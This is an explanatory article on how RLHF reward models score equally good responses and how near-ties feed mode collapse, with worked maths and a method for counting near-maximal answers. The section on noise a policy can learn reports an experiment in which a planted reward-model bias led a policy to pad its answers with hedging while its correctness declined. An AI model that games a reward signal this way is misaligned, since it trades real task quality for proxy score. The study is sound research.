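# How Reward Models Break Ties Between Equally Good Responses

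## From a reward score to a preferred answer

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores in the later stages of training a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback because the reward model learns from people's judgements (or from those of another AI standing in for people). It suits prompts where one response is plainly better than another. But many prompts have several equally good answers, and the reward model usually gives those answers different scores anyway.

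"Suggest a name for a cat" is a prompt of this kind. Another is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", an example from *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has at least six correct answers, counting singles and doubles. Yet trained models tend to repeat one answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 recent models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. They took the prompt from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which described the answers of 25 models as two clusters, rivers and weavers. The newer responses give less support for the second cluster. Weavers appear in 13.6% of them, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. Many of the rarer images come from responses that list several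 metaphors. Among responses that give only one, 85.1% use the river.

The same pattern is stronger in shorter answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak", although "beech" or "maple" would have been just as good. Word frequency does not explain most of these preferences, since the winning answer was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but almost no model names it as a vegetable. The models are also not simply copying a human habit, since their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which human data exist.

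Two responses of equal true quality form a tie, whatever scores a reward model gives them. Two responses whose scores differ by a small amount, δ, form a near-tie. One possible answer to the question about the oak is that training turns near-ties into strong preferences. To see how that could happen, we need to follow a score from its origin to its use.

### Training a reward model on pairs

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new date. The other suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. Most annotators would pick the first.

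Getting from verdicts to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers response a to response b is a's share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, this becomes

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

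The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that only differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 8 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues also derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a model of noisy judgment. In their model, a judge perceives each response's worth plus a random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice, this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

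Training then adjusts the network's parameters until the recorded verdicts are as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimize is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2. It keeps falling as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so training on any verdict pushes the two scores apart.

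That makes sense for the professor's email but is awkward for cat names. Each record in the data has a winner and a loser, with no option for a draw. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie: if many annotators compared the same two names and split evenly, the average loss would be lowest when the scores were equal. With only one judgment on the pair, the loss falls as the score of whichever name the annotator happened to choose rises above the other. Training on similar pairs may shift the scores the other way, since the same parameters score all of them, so the final gap depends on the balance of these effects.

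### Why two scores almost never match

Most reward models start as language models. In the standard construction that Lambert describes, the network reads the prompt and the response together, and its internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) is a long list of numbers. A small extra layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

Such a sum can take any value on the number line. Two different texts produce different internal states in the network, so their weighted sums will match exactly only by coincidence or because of rounding in the hardware. Two phrasings of the same river metaphor will normally get different scores. In Viswanathan and colleagues' terms, a continuous score puts responses in a strict total order, meaning that one of any two responses ranks above the other. By contrast, a program that checks an arithmetic answer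 and returns 1 or 0 gives all correct answers the same score, so they tie.

A very small gap between two scores isn't necessarily harmful in itself. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a 50.25% chance that judges would prefer the higher-scoring response, which is close to no preference. But the next stage of training maximizes the score rather than treating it as a probability.

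### Expected reward and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it might give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. The expected reward of a policy is the average score of its responses, weighted by their probabilities.

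Suppose a reward model scores two equally good cat names, giving Miso 2.00 and Pepper 1.99. A policy that gives each name half the time has an expected reward of 1.995, while one that always answers Miso has 2.00, the most that any mixture of the two can reach. Always answering Miso would still be optimal if the gap were a thousand times smaller. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the general point that maximizing reward alone drives a language model towards the single top-scoring text, and would do so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The exception is an exact tie for the top score, where every way of dividing probability among the tied responses has the same expected reward.

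The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weight β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized relative to the reward, so a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

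Suppose the reference model chooses Miso and Pepper equally often. Always choosing Miso would raise expected reward by 0.005 and KL divergence by log 2, or about 0.69. When β is 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.035, which outweighs the gain. When β is 0.005, the penalty is 0.0035, so always choosing Miso is better than keeping the even split. In both cases, a mixture between these two options is better still. The best mixture gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β).

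The penalty preserves the reference model's variety, but as a side effect it also preserves that model's habits. If the reference model already compares time to a river four times out of five, a policy that stays close to it will do so about as often.

### One round of GRPO

There are far too many possible responses to compute the expected reward exactly, so training works from samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to train a model on mathematics. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

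A round begins with a prompt and a group of G responses sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question; Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used eight. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the mean score of the group:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

The group-relative advantage of response i is its score minus the group's mean score, r_i − mean. The original version of GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, giving (r_i − mean) / std. This standard-deviation normalization puts every group on the same scale, however close together its scores are. Some later versions, including the one Li and colleagues propose, leave it out.

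Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It keeps each update small by removing any benefit from moving the probabilities past a set limit, and it also applies the KL penalty at this stage. It then samples the next round of responses from the changed policy.

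Now suppose a group consists of four metaphors for time, all equally good, with these scores:

| Metaphor | Score | Advantage (mean 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
| river | 2.03 | +0.03 |
| thief | 2.01 | +0.01 |
| sculptor | 1.99 | −0.01 |
| candle | 1.97 | −0.03 |

The update raises the probability of the river response and lowers that of the candle response, even though nothing was wrong with the candle response. An advantage measures only how a response scored relative to its group, so a response can fall below average even when the whole group is excellent. If all four scores had been exactly 2.00, every advantage would have been zero and the scores would not have changed the policy.

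One push this small is negligible, but a thousand in the same direction would add up. That happens if the reward model consistently scores river metaphors slightly higher. If the river response led only because of a lucky turn of phrase, a different metaphor would lead in another group, and the pushes would largely cancel. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that score differences between equally good responses often follow a pattern the policy can learn, rather than being noise that averages out.

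### Mode collapse has more than one cause

The mode of a distribution is its most frequent value. Mode collapse happens when a policy concentrates its probability on one or a few of the responses it could give. Two responses count as different here only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, which is the standard Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) use in *NoveltyBench*. By that standard, a model that gives only the river metaphor, in fifty different phrasings, has collapsed.

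The reward model does not cause all of this, because some of it appears before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning. In that stage, a model learns to imitate example responses, and no reward model scores its answers. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked a model that had just finished this stage to choose a random popular butterfly, and it answered "Monarch" 30 times out of 30. Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the answers that models share.

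Some of the concentration begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model that had only been pretrained and taught it how to lay out a metaphor, using examples about other topics. It already had favourite images for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. Even when they included an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still favoured the river. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences left by pretraining. Vo and colleagues saw repetition grow again in the stages after fine-tuning, but in the pipeline they studied, those stages train directly on preference pairs or automatically checkable answers, without a separately trained reward model. Near-ties in a reward model's scores are therefore one of several possible causes, and a policy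 may already have a favourite before reinforcement learning begins.

Within reinforcement learning, the score, the objective or the update can break a tie between two equally good responses. The reward model can give them different scores. The objective can turn that difference into a larger one between their probabilities, and it also carries over any difference in the probabilities the reference model gave them. The update can favour one response even when the scores are exactly equal, because it uses a small sample. If a group contains a poor answer and two good ones with identical scores, both good ones get the same positive advantage, but over many groups the one that the policy already produces more often will be sampled and reinforced more often.

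## When responses are equally good, and why a continuous score still separates them

To call two responses equally good, we need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that each response to a prompt has a true quality, u, which is always a whole number. Each prompt then has a limited number of quality levels. The prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has two levels, right and wrong, while a request for a cover letter might have ten. Two responses at the same level are tied.

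A lot depends on the whole numbers. If quality could take any value on a continuous scale, two different responses would almost never have exactly the same quality, just as two people almost never have exactly the same height. There would be no ties, and a strict ranking of all responses would be correct. A short result about accuracy makes the dependence explicit. Suppose a reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher or, when the two are equally good, gives them equal scores. Its accuracy is then a weighted sum of two probabilities:

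- Discriminative ability is the probability that it scores a better response above a worse one. Its weight is the share of pairs that differ in quality.
- Specificity is the probability that it gives equally good responses the same score. Its weight is the share of pairs that are ties.

If response quality is continuous, the share of ties is zero, so only the ranking matters. Oversensitivity, which means giving equally good responses different scores, would not arise.

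Viswanathan and colleagues defend the use of whole numbers by claiming that people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences between responses and that every prompt has a best and a worst possible class of response. They cite sources for both claims but test neither.

### Small differences that add up

The assumption suits factual questions but is harder to defend for open-ended ones. If a writer adds one needless adjective to a good product description, probably no reader will notice. After twenty such additions, the description is plainly worse, although no single one made a visible difference.

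This is a problem for any attempt to define levels by what people can perceive. Sharing a level is transitive, which means that if A is level with B, and B with C, then A is level with C. But as the adjectives show, readers may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still be able to tell A from C. If the first and last descriptions belong on different levels, then two neighbours somewhere in the chain must also be on different levels, even though no reader can tell them apart. By this standard, a reward model that gave those neighbours equal scores would be making a mistake.

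Groups of people can also detect differences that individuals cannot. Suppose 51% of readers would choose a river metaphor over a candle metaphor. Each reader might find the choice nearly arbitrary, but tens of thousands of comparisons would clearly show the preference. If quality means what a population prefers on average, there is no obvious smallest difference, because a larger sample can always reveal a smaller one.

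Viswanathan and colleagues expect average preferences between equally useful responses to be equal in most cases. They attribute exceptions to "rating indeterminacy", meaning that personal context, different readings of the task or bias influenced the raters. This lets them keep the levels, but we can no longer use a survey to determine whether two responses tie, because someone must first decide which preferences reflect quality.

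A more modest approach is to accept that quality may be continuous and ignore differences too small to matter to the person asking. A tolerance does this, but it has the same problem with chains of ties. With a tolerance of 0.10, a response at 2.00 ties with one at 1.94, which ties with one at 1.88, but the first and last are 0.12 apart, so they don't tie. Quality levels are therefore best seen as a simplification that is nearly exact for the Wimbledon question and rough for a metaphor.

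### Indifference and disagreement

Suppose 25 people compare two metaphors. In one case, all 25 say the metaphors are about equally good. In another, 12 strongly prefer the first metaphor, 12 strongly prefer the second, and one has no preference. The average preference is zero in both cases, and a Bradley–Terry model would give the two metaphors equal scores whether the group is indifferent or divided.

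Two responses can tie in average quality because everyone is indifferent between them or because people are divided, so a tie does not imply that each person would be equally happy with either. If everyone is indifferent, always giving the same metaphor leaves no one worse off on a single request, though it reduces variety over many. If people are divided, it gives about half of them the answer they like less. Equal scores would not solve this, because the policy would still have no information about who is asking.

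Most preference data cannot separate the two cases, because only a few people judge each item. Jiang and colleagues collected more judgments per item for Infinity-Chat, their dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They chose 50 prompts at random from a subset of 100 that people had confirmed were open-ended. For each prompt, they pooled responses from many models, sorted them into 15 clusters and took one response from each cluster, so that annotators would see different answers instead of paraphrases.

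Twenty-five people then rated each response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. In another part of the study, 25 people judged each of ten pairs of responses per prompt, which gave a further 12,500 judgments. The study recruited 2,296 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. All had English as their first language, and almost three quarters were from the United States or the United Kingdom, so even with 25 judgments per item, the study sampled a fairly narrow population.

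Annotators often disagreed about which response was better. For some pairs, their answers were spread almost evenly across all five options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. So at least some apparent ties in open-ended writing are divided opinions. The middle option read "similar / it's hard to tell which one is better", so people who saw no difference and people who could not decide both chose it.

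One of the study's measures again gives indifference and disagreement the same score. To find the most contested pairs, Jiang and colleagues add the votes for the more popular response to half of the "similar" votes, divide by the total and subtract the result from 1. The score is 0.5, the highest possible value, both when all 25 people answer "similar" and when 12 prefer each response and one answers "similar". For ratings of single responses, they use Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread and is zero when everyone gives the same one.

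### How far reward models agree with people

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models and four language-model judges, which grade responses according to written instructions. The judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, each with two sets of instructions. The researchers measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

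Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.330 for the reward models and 0.305 for the judges. The probability that an ordinary language model assigns to a response's text is a much cruder measure, but it did slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.361 across 56 models.

The researchers then kept only the responses that people had rated most alike. They tried several ways of choosing them, and the choice makes a large difference:

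| Responses compared | Reward models | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Most similar 40% within each prompt | 0.278 to 0.332 | 0.206 to 0.244 |
| Most similar 40% across all prompts | 0.096 to 0.164 | 0.091 to 0.121 |

For reward models, selecting within each prompt hardly lowers the correlation, and one method raises it slightly. This is probably because the selection keeps the differences between prompts. If one prompt drew mostly good responses and another mostly mediocre ones, a reward model could still reach a decent correlation by telling the two groups apart. Selecting across prompts removes most of these differences, because all the remaining responses have similar ratings.

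Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so the paired judgments are more relevant. The researchers kept the 300 pairs, out of 500, that annotators most often called similar. Among these, the correlation fell from 0.404 to 0.205 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 0.172 to 0.032 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. It fell less for GPT-4o when asked for an overall grade, from 0.239 to 0.179.

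Results were less consistent for contested responses. On the 60 with the most disagreement, the average correlation for reward models ranged from 0.081 to 0.322, depending on the measure of disagreement. With so few responses, sampling error alone is around 0.13.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated on responses of similar quality, but some of the fall in correlation would happen with any imperfect scorer. When responses are closer in quality, the differences between them are smaller, while the scorer's errors stay the same size. The human averages contain error too. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2. Among responses that were truly tied, the order of the human averages would be random, and even a perfect reward model would have a correlation of about zero with it.

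Correlation also doesn't depend on the absolute size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. The study is good evidence that a reward model's ranking of similar responses poorly predicts which one people prefer on average, but it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

### Perfect ranking without ties

A poor ranking of similar responses might suggest that the cure is a more accurate reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues use a simple model of scores to show that accuracy in ranking is not enough. They write the score of a response as

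r = s·u + d + η.

Here u is the response's quality level, s is the distance in score between neighbouring levels, and d is a constant added to every score for the prompt. The last term, η, is everything in the score that does not reflect quality, and it is uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2. Both s and d can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose s is 1 and d is 0, and someone asks for a cat name. Miso and Pepper are equally good answers, and "Cat" is a worse one:

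| Response | Quality u | Noise η | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miso | 2 | +0.30 | 2.30 |
| Pepper | 2 | −0.40 | 1.60 |
| Cat | 1 | +0.45 | 1.45 |

Both good names correctly score higher than the bad one. But their scores differ by 0.70, while the lower is only 0.15 above the bad name's.

This reward model always ranks a better response above a worse one. The better response is at least one quality level higher, which gives it a lead of at least s. The noise terms of any two responses differ by less than s, so noise can shrink the lead but never reverse it. The model therefore has a discriminative ability of 100% and would get a perfect score on a benchmark that only pairs good responses with bad ones.

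Its specificity is zero, because two continuous noise terms almost never match exactly. The gaps are also sizable, averaging a third of a level between two equally good responses. In a group of eight equally good responses with independent noise, the highest and lowest scores differ by seven ninths of a level on average.

### How much a tolerance can help

The obvious remedy is to treat two scores as tied if they differ by no more than εs, so that ε = 0.5 allows a gap of half a level. How often this works depends on the difference between two noise terms, which, divided by s, behaves like the difference between two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a random point in a unit square, where the area of a region is the probability of landing in it.

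For two equally good responses, the tolerance fails when the two numbers differ by more than ε. The points where this happens fill two triangles in opposite corners of the square, each with two sides of length 1 − ε. Their combined area is (1 − ε)², so

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

For responses on neighbouring levels, the better one starts with a lead of 1. The tolerance hides the difference if noise reduces that lead to ε or less, which takes a difference in noise of at least 1 − ε in the wrong direction. Those points fill a single triangle with two sides of length ε and an area of ε²/2, so

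discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2.

Responses two or more levels apart always differ by more than the tolerance, provided ε is below 1. Neighbouring levels are therefore the hardest case. A few values show the trade-off:

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
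| 0.9 | 59.5% | 99% | 79% |

The average of the two measures is 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4. Its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, is zero at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6. If ties and neighbouring levels are equally common, a gap is more likely to come from a tie when it is smaller than two thirds of a level, and from a real difference when it is larger.

A tolerance is not enough because it depends only on the distance between two scores. In the cat-name example, a tolerance large enough to tie Miso with Pepper would also tie Pepper with "Cat". A cut-off at 1.5, halfway between the two levels, sorts all three correctly. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that such a midpoint gives perfect discriminative ability and perfect specificity when there are two levels, and this result motivates their method of clustering scores. Using a midpoint requires knowing or estimating where the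 levels are.

The 5/6 limit also depends on the width of the noise, which in this model fills the entire space between levels. If the noise were only half as wide, running from −s/4 to s/4, the scores of equally good responses would always differ by less than s/2, and those of unequal responses by more. A tolerance of s/2 would then classify every pair correctly.

Noise in a real reward model may also have no strict limits, so Viswanathan and colleagues repeat the analysis with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. The key quantity is ρ, the distance between levels divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With Φ(z) as the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the two measures become

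discriminative ability = Φ(ρ(1 − ε)/√2) and specificity = 2Φ(ερ/√2) − 1.

When ρ is 2, the reward model ranks 92% of neighbouring pairs correctly with no tolerance. A tolerance of half a level lowers that to 76% and raises specificity to 52%. When ρ is 4, the same tolerance gives 92% correct rankings and 84% specificity, a better average than 5/6. A tolerance works better when there is less noise, but in both cases specificity is zero without one.

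All of these figures are based on the assumptions that scores rise in equal steps with quality and that the noise is equally wide at every level. The authors doubt that the noise would be constant in practice. The formulas are more useful for showing how a problem can arise than for predicting how a particular reward model will behave.

They also help answer the objection that quality may be continuous. Suppose one response is better than another by only a twentieth of a level. With the uniform noise above, it would get the higher score about 55% of the time. So even if exact ties never occur, the ranking of nearly equal responses would be mostly noise.

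### Noise that a policy can learn

A reward model computes the noise term η from the prompt and the response, so in ordinary use, scoring the same response again gives the same η. Averaging repeated scores therefore doesn't remove it, unlike the random error in a thermometer's readings. η is random only in the sense that the policy samples different responses, each with its own fixed value.

A response with a positive η therefore gets the same bonus every time the policy produces it. A one-word answer such as "oak" can recur exactly. Longer responses rarely repeat word for word, so a policy can exploit their η only if η depends on features that many responses share, such as the river image or confident phrasing. Viswanathan and colleagues are concerned about the case where such a pattern is easier to learn than quality.

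They built an example of this case by training a reward model on a mixture of response pairs. In 80% of the pairs, one response was correct and the other was incorrect. In the other 20%, the two responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, but one used hedging words such as "possibly", and the data marked that one as better. The preference for hedging therefore came entirely from pairs that were tied on correctness.

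The researchers then trained a policy on the reward model's scores. Early in training, the policy said the answer to a riddle was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or bar. By step 112, "possibly" appeared throughout its answer. Across the test, correctness improved at first and then declined as the hedging increased. The result shows that a minority of labels on tied pairs can teach a reward model a preference strong enough that a policy exploits it and gets worse at the task. Because the researchers planted this bias, they could not tell from the result how common such patterns are in ordinary reward models.

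### A gap between two correct answers

Sometimes the training method itself labels tied pairs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to keep improving a reward model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's own responses and no new human labels. One simple baseline labels the highest-scoring response in each group as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then trains the reward model on that pair with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

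In their example, the prompt asks for the topic of a passage about early colour film. One response, "Color cinematography", scores 7.469, and another, "Color motion-picture photography", scores 7.719. Both are correct and mean the same thing, so this is a tie even by a strict standard.

A gap of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% chance that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer, but the baseline treats that answer as definitely better. The Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is 0.58, and widening the gap reduces it. Wang and colleagues point out that no difference in quality justifies a wider gap, so the reward model can only widen it by relying on superficial features such as word choice.

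The method is also circular because the reward model's own scores determine the label. Whichever phrase already scores higher becomes the winner. The proposed alternative compares each response with a learned estimate of the prompt's average score, which is 5.375 here. Both responses score above it, so neither is treated as the loser.

The example explains how the gap between the two scores could widen, but Wang and colleagues did not report the scores after further training, so they have not shown that it did. The baseline also did no obvious damage overall. Its average on six reward-model benchmarks was 76.0 before the extra training, and afterwards it was 76.0 with one policy and 76.1 with another. It gained a point or more on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to stylistic bias, and lost 1.5 points on JudgeBench, which tests judgments of complex responses. Ordinary preference data do not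 have the same circularity, because the label comes from an annotator, and the next annotator may choose the other phrase.

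## Counting the distinct responses near a reward model's maximum

The gap between two correct answers doesn't tell us how many others a policy could have given at almost no cost in reward. For that we need a count, which takes one prompt and one reward model:

1. Sample n responses and score each of them.
2. Group the responses into semantic classes, so that two responses share a class if they say the same thing in different words.
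3. Give each class the score of its best response.
4. Count the classes whose score lies within a tolerance ε of the highest score found.

The classes that pass the last step form the near-maximal set. If R(c) is the best score in class c and R_max is the best score overall, the set contains every class with R(c) ≥ R_max − ε. The third step uses the best score rather than the average because a policy can learn to produce the best phrasing of an idea, so a few clumsy candle metaphors shouldn't lower the score of the whole candle class.

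The count is based on the reward model's scores, not the true quality of the responses, so it includes wrong answers that score near the maximum and leaves out right answers that score low.

### Wimbledon 2019

Viswanathan and colleagues list eight candidate answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", six correct and two wrong, and score them with two open reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM. Each name is a class of its own, so grouping is easy. These are Skywork V1's scores for five of the correct answers and both wrong ones:

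| Answer | Title won | Score | Gap to the top | Count when ε reaches the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 | 6.9 | 3 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 | 14.1 | 4 |
| Jack Sock | none (wrong) | −18.8 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 | 18.0 | 6 |
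| Martina Hingis | none (wrong) | −21.9 | 20.6 | 7 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the near-maximal set contains only Djokovic. It has two members at tolerances of 0.5 and 3, three at 7, and four at 15. Any tolerance that includes all five correct answers also includes a wrong one, because Farah, who won a title, scores below Sock, who didn't.

The sixth correct answer is Simona Halep, the women's singles champion. Skywork V1 must have scored her above −15.8, because its discriminative ability could not otherwise reach the reported 83.3% at a tolerance of 3. The reported specificity of 25% suggests that her score was within 3 of both Djokovic's and Strýcová's, which would raise the count at that tolerance from two to three.

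These gaps are very large for answers of equal quality. Hsieh and Strýcová won the same final as partners, yet their scores are 6.5 apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between Djokovic and Cabal implies odds of more than a million to one that a judge would prefer Djokovic.

ArmoRM's scores are on a much smaller scale, from 0.031 to 0.084. Djokovic again scores highest, followed by Halep at 0.074, and Sock (0.035) scores above both men's doubles champions. A tolerance of 0.1 leaves only Djokovic in the near-maximal set among the seven Skywork V1 scores, but would include all eight names for ArmoRM.

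### Choosing the tolerance

*RLBFF* (2025), which proposes training reward models on yes-or-no criteria, points out that Bradley–Terry scores are not calibrated across prompts. That rules out a fixed cut-off, such as counting every response that scores above zero. A fixed ε could still work, because it depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, but it fails when the size of those gaps also varies, as it does between Skywork V1 and ArmoRM.

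One way to set ε is to start from the KL penalty. If the reference model produces two responses equally often, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one exp(δ/β) times as likely, where δ is the gap between their scores. Suppose we call two responses tied when the policy would favour one by no more than two to one. Then

ε = β × log 2.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies with β at 0.05 and 0.01, which gives tolerances of 0.035 and 0.007. Li and colleagues used 0.001 for open-ended prompts, which gives 0.0007. None of these tolerances is wide enough to count Strýcová alongside Djokovic. This kind of tolerance is suited to finding which answers would survive if training ran to its optimum. It is a strict standard because real training usually stops earlier.

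The tolerance can also be a share of the spread, the distance between the highest and lowest scores for the prompt. A tenth of the spread is about 2.1 for the seven Skywork V1 scores above and 0.005 for ArmoRM, giving counts of two and one. This tolerance adapts to each model's scale, but it depends on the lowest-scoring response in the sample. One nonsense answer with a score of −75 would raise Skywork V1's tolerance to 7.4 and bring Hsieh into the set, even though Hsieh's score had not changed.

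A cutoff set as a share of the spread also undercounts when every response is equally good, because it always excludes the lowest-scoring response. Suppose there are eight such responses, each in its own class, and their scores differ only by uniform noise. The highest and lowest scores define the spread, and each of the other six has a one in ten chance of landing in the top tenth. The average count is therefore 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, when the right answer is eight.

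Responses can also be grouped using the reward model's own uncertainty, which might seem more principled. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, scoring each response four times with a random 2% of the network switched off each time. They then take the standard deviation of the four scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, this gives the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than some amount Δ. Two responses can share a group only if this probability exceeds a threshold p*.

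The researchers chose Δ and p* by tuning them on 13 handwritten prompts. They set Δ to 10 for Skywork V1 and 0.08 for ArmoRM, and p* to 0.8 for both. For Skywork V1, these values would tie Hsieh with Djokovic as long as the standard deviation of each score was below about 2.6. For ArmoRM, 0.08 is wider than the whole range of the Wimbledon scores, so all eight names, including the wrong ones, would tie unless dropout moved the scores a lot.

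This rule requires confidence that the gap is small, so with p* at 0.8, noisier scores make a tie harder to declare. Uncertainty about which response is better is not enough. Most of the tolerance comes from Δ, and uncertainty only reduces it.

Zhang and colleagues avoid an explicit tolerance by converting scores from a Skywork reward model into whole numbers from 1 to 10. They set the boundaries between these ten bands so that the distribution of scores for 2,400 responses matched that of GPT-4's ratings. Responses in the same band tie, but two responses with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The bands are also the same for every prompt, which uncalibrated scores don't justify.

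### Who writes the responses

A count of distinct responses near the maximum can include only responses that were sampled. Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from each of 20 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 distinct responses, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. With ten responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on those prompts, the near-maximal count would therefore average less than two for any reward model or tolerance, and it would mostly measure how repetitive the generator is.

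Smaller models gave more variety, but it wasn't always useful. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct responses, the most of any model, but its utility score, which credits each new response according to its quality, was 2.81 out of 10. Gemma 2 2B averaged fewer distinct responses (5.66) but scored 4.63. Additional distinct responses don't raise the number near the reward model's maximum if they score badly.

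The right source of responses depends on the purpose. Responses should come from the policy if the goal is to predict what a training run will do, because the update uses only the policy's own responses. If the goal is to describe the reward model itself, it is better to pool responses from many models and from people.

Pooling responses from several language models also guards against bias toward any one model's responses. *RewardBench 2*, a reward model benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), compared reward models' scores for eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If all the samples came from one language model, a reward model built on it or a close relative could score them differently for reasons unrelated to quality.

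### How the sample size moves the maximum

More samples can raise or lower the count. Suppose three classes score 2.00, 1.95 and 1.92, and the tolerance is 0.10, so the count is three. If the next sample is a new class at 2.08, the cut-off rises from 1.90 to 1.98 and the count falls to two.

The maximum score rises slowly as the sample grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Counts from 10 and 1,000 responses are therefore not comparable, even for the same prompt and tolerance.

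Unequal sampling can also exclude rarely sampled classes from the count. Suppose 40 of 50 metaphors for time use a river and one uses a candle, and both kinds have the same normal distribution of scores. On average, the best river metaphor will score about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the candle metaphor will score at the mean. The candle metaphor may therefore be left out of the near-maximal set only because its class was sampled once. A fairer count would collect the same number of phrasings for every class, perhaps by asking a model to rewrite one metaphor from each class ten times.

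### Deciding which responses say the same thing

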